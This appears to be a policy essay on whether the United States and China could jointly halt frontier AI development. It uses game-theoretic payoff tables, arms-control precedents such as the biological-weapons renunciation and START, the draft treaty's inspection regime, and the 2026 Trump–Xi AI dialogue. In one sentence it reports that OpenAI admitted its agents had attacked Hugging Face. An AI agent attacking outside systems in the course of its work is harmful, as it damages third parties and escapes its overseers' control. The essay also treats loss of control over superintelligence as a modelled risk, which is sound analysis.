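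China's official documents are less specific. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare, in which AI plays a central part, as on the horizon. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces, and of the means to counter them. China has also argued for caution, saying in a 2021 position paper on military AI that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage through the technology.

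These documents set goals but contain little information about how far Chinese units already depend on AI. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. This suggests interest, but a tender is only a request to buy something. We don't know of any Chinese case like the removal of Claude, but the government would probably have kept one secret.

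### How budgets and secrecy create defenders

When a military programme gets its own line in the budget, people begin to depend on the money. An office exists to spend it, officers build careers on the programme, and companies hire staff in the districts of legislators who vote on its funding. President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977, but Congress kept paying for test flights, and the main contractor had spread the work across most of the states. President Reagan revived the bomber in 1981, and the air force eventually received 100.

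Military AI is beginning to gain defenders. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. Most of that was for drones, which a ban on training new general-purpose models would leave largely unaffected. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with US national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, but Maven could also keep running on existing models under such a ban.

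The makers of frontier models depend much less on military money than the makers of bombers. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, when its annual revenue was already $14 billion, so losing the agreement would hardly have hurt. However, the company told Judge Lin that the wider ban, which also frightened off contractors and other customers, could cost it billions. The Pentagon can therefore put pressure on an AI company through its other customers, but AI companies have little financial reason to defend a particular military programme.

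Secrecy makes a programme's defenders more persuasive, because few outsiders can check what they claim. An official can tell a congressional committee behind closed doors that a model saved lives in Iran, and a critic without a security clearance can't examine the evidence. The legislators who can examine it mostly sit on the committees for the armed forces and intelligence, where members tend to support the programmes they oversee. But when a programme is secret, fewer people know that they would lose from its cancellation, which makes it easier for a determined president to end.

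### Why Nixon could give up biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to destroy its stocks, and limited further research to defence. The US programme was more than 25 years old and had produced weapons from the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that such weapons could infect people across a very large area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wanted to keep a biological option.

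Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes how a government review led the United States to renounce biological weapons. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. Many officials also doubted that biological weapons would be useful in battle, because they act slowly and depend on the weather. The weapons were also cheap, so by developing them the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it. It therefore stood to gain if everyone regarded biological weapons as illegitimate.

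Political conditions were also unusually favourable. Public anger had grown after thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968, although the likely cause was nerve gas. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for the review. Nixon could act by presidential order, without a vote in Congress, and no large commercial industry depended on the weapons. The government later turned part of the programme's main laboratory, in Maryland, into a cancer research centre, which gave some of its scientists other work.

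The argument about cheap weapons applies fairly well to AI. A country that leads in AI pays for most of the discoveries, and weaker states and criminals can then copy them at much lower cost. A president could order the Pentagon to stop adopting newer models, and could do so without asking Congress, but that would not stop companies from training them.

The other conditions are mostly missing. Officers find AI useful and want more of it, and a very large industry would fight a halt. Armed forces also lack a substitute for more capable models, whereas the United States had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. Existing models could serve as a substitute if armed forces come to think they are good enough.

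Nixon could also give up biological weapons without knowing whether the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its programme for years afterwards. The United States could survive being deceived because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war would not accept that risk, and would want to inspect its rival's military data centres before it gave up anything.

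## Why the United States and China may not stop together

A common objection to a joint halt is that each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If China continues, the United States has to keep up, and if China stops, the United States can win easily. Chinese leaders can reason the same way, so both countries continue even if both would prefer a joint halt. Whether this reasoning holds depends on how dangerous the race is and how much there is to win.

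### A game between two states

Suppose each state can either hold, which means that it stops developing more capable AI, or race. If both hold, each scores 0. Winning the race is worth 10, and losing it costs 10. A state that races alone always wins. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so for each state the gain and the loss cancel out on average. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which costs both states a further 90. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. One state's expected scores are then:

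| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −10 − 90p |
| Race | 10 − 90p | −90q |

If p = 5% and q = 8%, a state that races alone expects 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, which is better than the 0 it would get if both held. If its rival races, it expects −10 − 4.5 = −14.5 from holding and −7.2 from racing. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and each expects −7.2, although they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that opponents of a joint halt usually describe.

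The result changes if racing is more dangerous:

| p | q | Race alone | Hold while rival races | Both race | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5.5 | −14.5 | −7.2 | Race in either case |
| 20% | 25% | −8 | −28 | −22.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 35% | −8 | −28 | −31.5 | Hold in either case |

At 20 and 25 per cent, each state prefers to hold if the other holds and to race if the other races. This is an assurance game, which some AI companies may also be in. Holding is 8 points better than racing if the rival holds and 5.5 points worse if the rival races, so a state should hold if it is at least 41 per cent sure that its rival will hold. At 20 and 35 per cent, each state should hold even if it is certain that the other will race.

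Two comparisons decide which game the states are in. Racing against a state that holds pays off if

p < 10/90, or about 11 per cent.

Racing against a state that also races pays off if

q − p < 10/90.

A state whose rival is going to race anyway already faces most of the risk, and joining adds only the danger from a second racer. The state may therefore join a race that it considers very dangerous. This is why a joint halt is much easier to justify than a unilateral one.

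If p is 5 per cent and q is 20 per cent, each state would rather race if the other holds, but hold if the other races. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each state then has a reason to look as if it will never stop, so that the other gives way. If both do this convincingly, they end up in a race that neither wanted.

### What the game leaves out

The states in this game choose once and can't change course. A real race would take years, and a state that noticed its rival cheating could resume development. The cheater would then gain a head start rather than win outright, so holding back would be less risky if violations could be detected early enough.

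Other omissions make restraint look too attractive. For example, the game ignores benefits that both countries would enjoy whoever won, such as new medicines. If these are worth 10 to each state whenever anyone races, racing alone at p = 20% scores 2 instead of −8, and the assurance game at 20 and 25 per cent becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore accept that it is quite dangerous and still expect a joint halt to fail.

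The game also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although in the United States private companies do most of the AI development and a president would need a law to stop them. It leaves out other countries and the option of slowing down. Its numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

### A more detailed model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

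The model's two states can differ in strength, so one, the frontrunner, may be more likely to win than the other, the laggard. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The model expresses the harm from losing control of a superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1. It also includes uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When this uncertainty is greater, being ahead or moving faster has less effect on who wins.

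In this model, a state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. That figure is an informed guess based on surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite. The figure also fits the simpler game fairly well. If the states are equally strong and uncertainty is low, a lone racer wins about 82 per cent of the time, so p is about 12 per cent and q is 15 per cent.

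The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for equally strong states. Each number is how large the harm from losing control must be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, before pausing is the better choice.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
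| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the cost is below the first number, both states race. Between the two numbers, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above the second number, both pause even without an agreement. When the states are unequal, the frontrunner may instead pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

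Someone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would presumably rate it as more than nine times as bad as winning is good, which would meet these thresholds. But the paper's equations assume that somebody still wins when both states pause. That kind of pause resembles developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep both states from winning for as long as it lasted. If a joint pause left each state with nothing, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for careful joint development than for a ban.

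Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024: open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a declaration signed by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the new government institutes that test AI models. They leave out that President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and that three weeks later the United States refused to sign the declaration of the next major AI summit, in Paris. Concern has probably grown again since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it doesn't rise steadily, and a new president can immediately reverse a government's position.

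### Why leaders' beliefs matter more than the real danger

Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive. If p is really 20 per cent but a president believes it is 5 per cent, he will race, and the true figure will affect only what happens afterwards. Conversely, a president who wrongly believed that p was 20 per cent might give up a technology that was fairly safe.

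Each leader's choice also depends on what he thinks the other believes. Suppose an American president puts the probabilities at 20 and 25 per cent, so that he would hold if China held. If he thinks Chinese leaders put p at only 5 per cent, he will expect them to race whatever he does, and he will race as well. Two leaders who both privately fear a catastrophe could race because neither knows the other is afraid.

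The United States and China can't solve this problem just by telling each other that the race is dangerous. A leader who wanted to win would gain by convincing his rival that it was too dangerous, so each has reason to doubt the other's warnings. A warning is more credible if it harms the interests of whoever gives it. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face was easy to believe because it embarrassed the company. A government that stopped one of its own large training projects and explained why would be more convincing than one that gave a speech about risk.

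Leaders also have to judge how much winning is worth. If a president valued winning at 30 and losing at -30, racing alone would look attractive unless p was above a third. A leader who thinks the prize is large and the danger small will race in almost any version of the game. Trump has described AI as a winner-take-all race. He called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

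### What Trump and Xi agreed

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
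| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts are nearly identical in substance. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it, and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Here the term just means AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't imply that the two governments are discussing a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense.

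Neither text limits what either country may develop. Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes this omission in the American text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. On 19 November the governments were still working out the details of the channel, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

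The two countries' dialogue on AI is part of their trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both, and they held the first session on AI during trade talks on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often, but trade disputes could disrupt it. China has broken off useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It is unclear whether the AI session due in November took place.

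Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). None of this would slow either country down, but it could show each government how dangerous the other thinks AI is, which is useful information in an assurance game. A report from one side of a serious failure it could have hidden would be more useful.

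The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even a written agreement would limit how armed forces use AI and leave both countries free to develop it. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with their competition (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

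### Why the leader resists a freeze

On 26 September, the day the Chinese government published its account of the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half," and said some people put it at two years. As a reason for keeping China at a distance, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

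Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only about six months. Bessent has said that China is probably many years behind in chips, but a country can build a competitive model with worse chips if it uses more of them or better algorithms. Trump believes the lead is long, and his belief is what matters for the decision on whether to stop.

A long lead changes the game. Suppose that in a race between the two states, the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning. At q = 8%, its expected score is

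0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 7.2 = 0.8,

and the follower's is −15.2. The leader now slightly prefers a race to a joint halt, so it would refuse a treaty even if it were certain that the follower would comply. The change happens when the leader's chance of winning passes 86 per cent. But there is a limit to this effect. If q is above about 11 per cent, even a state that is certain to win does better with a halt. A president can therefore refuse to stop because he is ahead only if he also thinks that the danger is moderate.

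Trump's public statements are not conclusive evidence of what he would accept, because a negotiator who wants good terms has reason to say he doesn't need a deal. He has also been inconsistent. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told the other leaders there that he would not allow rules that control or stifle the technology, but Fox News reported that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His officials have been more consistent. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance," Stan reports.

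### Why the follower suspects one

In this game, which assumes that a halt leaves the two states equal, the follower should want a halt more than the leader does, because the follower is likely to end up worse off in a race. Under the draft treaty, however, American companies could keep their better models and their larger supply of chips to run them. A Chinese official might reasonably think the treaty would make the American lead permanent and use inspectors to protect it.

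China has before rejected an arms control agreement that it thought would lock in other countries' lead. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly. It carried out its first test, in the atmosphere, in October 1964. It did not join the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1992.

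American policy gives China new reasons to be suspicious. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected more American restrictions. If the United States proposed a limit on training soon after limiting China's chips, many people in Beijing would assume both had the same purpose.

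Each government could honestly argue that the same treaty favors the other. American negotiators could complain that it favors China, because a training compute threshold would apply equally to both countries and the United States would lose much of the benefit of having more chips.

The model by Roussel and colleagues seems to contradict this account, because its frontrunner is the state most willing to pause. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes all, and the frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. The frontrunner will then pause whenever the laggard does, however small the cost of losing control, but the laggard will join it only if that cost is at least 3.6 times the benefit of winning. The laggard has more reason to object because a frontrunner that pauses in this model keeps its lead and probably wins later. A ban that permanently removes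 the prize is worse for the leader. An agreement would therefore have to specify what happens to the two countries' positions while it lasts and after it ends.

States have agreed on such terms in the past. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. The ratio preserved the existing ranking, so the two leading navies could accept it, and Japan avoided a building race with a much richer country. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and Japan announced at the end of 1934 that it would leave, but by then the treaty had limited battleships for more than a decade.

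### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Americans who oppose restraint usually assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is in such a race and worries that American talk of a race could start one by convincing Chinese leaders that they have to compete.

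China's official plans mostly concern the use of AI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it doesn't single out superintelligence. In August 2025 the government called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both adoption targets with models not much better than today's.

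One important official text points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to the risks. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that can do most things a human can. But it can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes any modern chatbot. The statement is weak evidence of China's aims because the phrase could describe either a plan to replace human researchers or a plan to use chatbots like ChatGPT.

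Chinese companies are more explicit. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's goal is artificial general intelligence. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite this as an example of what critics of a moratorium fear. But Alibaba planned to spend the money over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the four big American companies plan to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026. Chinese spending is serious, but it doesn't suggest that the country is putting everything it has into winning.

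China's chip purchases also suggest that speed is not its only priority. The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If China thought the race would be over in two years, it would probably buy every good chip available. This is only moderate evidence, because China might also choose to build its own chips if it expected a long race or feared that Washington would cut off supplies.

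In his speeches, Xi presents China as a supporter of shared AI. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country," according to The Daily Jagran, and he has encouraged the use of open-source models. China also says the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A state that wanted a decisive advantage from its best models would be unlikely to let its companies give them away. However, publishing models is also a good strategy for a country that is behind, because it attracts users abroad and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

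The evidence that China is racing comes largely from American officials. A memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the accusation is true, some people in China badly want to keep up. But copying American models is a cheap way to stay close behind, so it is weak evidence that the government wants to reach superintelligence first.

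On balance, the public evidence suggests that China wants to lead in useful AI and to stop depending on American technology. There is much less evidence that its leaders expect superintelligence soon or have organised the country to build it. This judgement is uncertain because China could be running a secret programme and its leaders could change their minds quickly after a breakthrough.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's aims, an agreement could fail. Chinese companies would keep training better models for ordinary commercial reasons, and a treaty would have to stop them. American negotiators need to know whether China would stop if the United States did, and China could refuse even if it doesn't want to build superintelligence.

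China's aims affect how hard it would be to persuade. Suppose Chinese leaders valued winning at only 3 and losing at only −3. At p = 5% and q = 8%, they would score −1.5 by racing alone, so they would rather hold if the United States held. If the United States raced, they would score −7.5 by holding and −7.2 by racing, so they would race. An American observer would then see China racing and conclude that it had always meant to, when it was only responding to the United States.

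### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some agreements are possible only if states make them early. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Every state has a reason to agree to share power while it is unclear which would gain the most from this progress, but a state that knows it will win has little reason to share. Early agreement would work like fire insurance, which people buy before they know whose house will burn.

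The game gives the same result. When each state has an even chance of winning, both expect a payoff of −7.2 from a race at q = 8%, so both gain from a halt. When the leader's chance exceeds 86%, it no longer gains from a halt, and a deal is impossible unless the follower can offer something else, such as trade concessions.

The agreements that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind would share power after advanced AI arrives. They wouldn't stop anyone from building it, but they could make a halt easier. Suppose both states promise that the winner will share its gains, so that winning is worth only 3 and losing only −3. The prisoner's dilemma at 5 and 8 per cent then becomes an assurance game, in which each state is willing to hold if the other does. Roussel and colleagues also find that reducing the winner's advantage lowers all their thresholds for pausing.

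Such a promise would be hard to make credible. A state with superintelligence might be strong enough to break any agreement it had signed, and the loser would have no way to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, so that no single country could take control, but this would do nothing to reassure China.

The argument that an even contest would make a deal easier also depends on both governments admitting that they don't know who will win. Trump says he does know, so he has little interest in a deal as insurance against losing. Chinese leaders might be more interested, but if they believe their chip industry will catch up in a few years, they have a reason to wait and negotiate from a stronger position.

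## Inspection, enforcement and states outside a US–China agreement

If the United States and China agreed to stop developing advanced AI, each would want to check that the other had stopped. Each would have to send inspectors into some of the other's most secret buildings. A government that dislikes restraint can therefore block it by refusing inspections, without saying that it opposes a halt.

### What inspectors would need to see

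An inspecting state would need to know where the other country keeps its AI chips and what those chips are computing. It would also want some assurance that no secret data centres or research programmes exist. This last demand is the hardest to meet, because a country can't directly show inspectors that something doesn't exist. Barnett points out that refusing access to classified research is a problem even if a country has no secret AI programme, since its rivals can't tell whether it has one.

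If the Pentagon kept 5,000 AI chips at an air base to run existing language models for intelligence analysts, the draft treaty would allow it, but China would want to check that the chips were not training anything new. Its inspectors would learn the chips' location, which would help Chinese missile planners. They would also want to see how the chips were wired together and how heavily they were being used. If the analysts were preparing a raid like the one on Venezuela, a jump in power use might reveal it. The inspectors might also ask to repeat some of the calculations, which would involve classified data. Being near the hardware could also give them a chance to steal valuable model weights.

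American inspectors would cause the same problems for the Chinese army. China might object even more strongly, because the weaker of two rivals often benefits when the other doesn't know its exact capabilities.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states forgo many arms control agreements because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Iraq had reason to fear this in the 1990s. In early 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed the country, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

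As a concession to armed forces, the draft treaty would let inspectors rely more on automatic instruments and visit less often at sensitive sites. One method is to check the cables between chips. With 2025 techniques, training needs much faster connections than inference, so inspectors could confirm that a military cluster had only slow cables, seal it and leave. But researchers are learning to train models over slow connections, which would make this check less reliable. A state that wanted to cheat would also choose the sites with the lightest inspections.

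### What the draft treaty demands

Scher and colleagues set out these inspection rules:

| What inspectors need to know | What each state would have to accept |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A register of every large cluster, with locations and serial numbers where available, updated every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before any chips move |
| What they run | Permanent checks on site, which could include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated calculations |
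| Whether secret sites exist | Up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year, with access within 24 hours |
| Whether secret research exists | Interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and foreign auditors inside some organisations |

The executive council, which acts only by consensus, would have to approve each inspection of a suspected site, so China could veto an inspection in China. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

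Each side could still draw conclusions from the other's veto. If Beijing blocked a visit to a building that the US had been watching by satellite, Washington would probably assume that China was violating the agreement. It could then threaten to leave, but it would have no proof to show its allies.

Other clauses of the treaty would also be unpopular. A training run between the two compute thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a medium-sized model. The treaty body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine. Each country would also have to offer asylum to people who exposed violations, which the Chinese government would probably see as an invitation to Chinese scientists to defect.

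AI research may be easier to monitor than it seems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. If fifty of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services might notice. A small group working on an entirely new approach would be much harder to find.

### Checking from a distance

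States can check some things without entering each other's buildings. Scher and colleagues rate how well each method of doing this would work against a state trying to hide chips. Their ratings are judgements, and the times they give assume that the chips run at a realistic speed.

| Size of cluster, in H100 chips | Time to reach the upper training limit | Satellite images | Power use | Supply-chain records |
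|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little use | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Little use | Little use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Little use | Little use | Very useful |

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need substations, power lines and a lot of cooling. A state could put one inside an old aluminium smelter, which already has the power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting smelters too. But a thousand H100s draw only about 0.7 megawatts, which is not much for a large hospital or office building, so satellites might well miss them. They could exceed the upper training limit in less than two weeks.

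A run just over the limit would not be very dangerous today, since such runs are already common. A run a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips more than three years, but 10,000 chips only four months. Remote methods are therefore best at finding the clusters that matter most. This advantage will shrink if better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models.

Supply-chain records work for clusters of every size, because somebody made and sold each chip, but they work much less well for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred clusters of a thousand chips each.

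### The START precedent

Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. In START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules. The talks began in 1982, broke down for more than a year, and ended when the two countries signed the treaty in July 1991. It took effect in 1994, and the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections over the next few years.

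Each country told the other where it kept its long-range nuclear weapons and shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Inspectors could visit a missile base at short notice and count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid the warheads' design. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors also kept watch outside certain factories. They couldn't go inside, but they could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles that came out.

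For decades, the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections, calling them an excuse for spying. Early in 1987, the Reagan administration demanded the right to inspect suspected sites anywhere. When Gorbachev seemed ready to agree, American officials began to imagine Soviet inspectors in US weapons plants and intelligence buildings, and dropped the demand. A government that asks for strict inspections today may be counting on its rival to refuse.

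AI chips would be harder to inspect than missiles. Missiles are large and have one purpose, so counting them is usually enough, but counting chips wouldn't reveal what they are computing. Most AI chips also belong to companies with trade secrets to protect, whereas missiles belong to governments. Cheating would matter more too. A country that hid 50 warheads when its rival had 6,000 would have gained very little, but one secret training project might be enough to win a race to superintelligence.

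START is also weaker evidence than Barnett suggests that rivals who distrust each other can agree to inspections. The talks failed in the early 1980s, when relations were at their worst, and succeeded after Gorbachev had begun to withdraw from the Cold War. They show that rivals can agree to inspections when relations are improving, but American relations with China may not improve in time.

The inspections have since ended. A successor treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the United States and Russia made eighteen visits a year before the pandemic. The visits stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies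 were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons.

Without inspections, the United States could no longer be sure that Russia was keeping its promise to observe the limits in New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* includes an official assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an official American reply (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). That left the two countries with no binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.

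### What makes a threat believable

Inspections only deter cheating if the cheater expects something bad to follow. Let s be the chance, as the violator sees it, that its rival will spot the violation, and let e be the chance that the rival will then act. If the violator gains G by getting away with it and loses L if its rival acts, it should comply when

s × e > G / (G + L).

If G and L are both 10, the product of s and e has to exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. A violator that puts s at 70 per cent and e at 60 per cent gets a product of 42 per cent, so it cheats, even though it thinks detection and punishment are each more likely than not.

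A harsher punishment can fail to deter a violator who doubts that anyone would carry it out. If L rises to 30, the product only has to exceed 25 per cent. But if the punishment is an air strike that could start a war, e might fall to 20 per cent. The product would then be 14 per cent, and the violator would still cheat.

Partly for this reason, the draft treaty starts with mild measures. An accused state would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, again only by consensus. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could act alone, with cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes, and the other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate. Few American senators would want to defend a vote for a treaty that allowed China, in some circumstances, to bomb a data centre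 in Texas.

Barnett replies that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would also be frightened enough to enforce the rules. This seems right about a large and obvious violation soon after the treaty took effect, but it is less convincing for a small one. A president who thought a single illegal training run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe would not risk a nuclear war over it, and a violator could break the rules in many small steps. Leaders also change, so a treaty meant to last decades would depend on presidents who had not been in office when everyone was alarmed.

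China's first atomic bomb is a test case for Barnett's reply. President Kennedy was extremely worried about a nuclear China, and in 1963 his envoy asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action to prevent it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Threats of force are more believable against a small country than between the United States and China.

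Countries that need each other's goods also find it difficult to punish each other economically. In October 2025 China responded to new American export restrictions by tightening controls on rare earths, metals that many industries depend on, and within weeks both governments had backed down. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department says it began investigating the company in 2024. If Trump was right, the United States hesitated to enforce its own rules against China because it wanted to preserve good relations.

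The most believable threat either country could make to deter violations is probably to restart its own AI programme. This requires no attack, and companies would be keen to help. But the violator would have a head start, and if both countries were racing again, the agreement would have failed.

### Deterrence without a treaty

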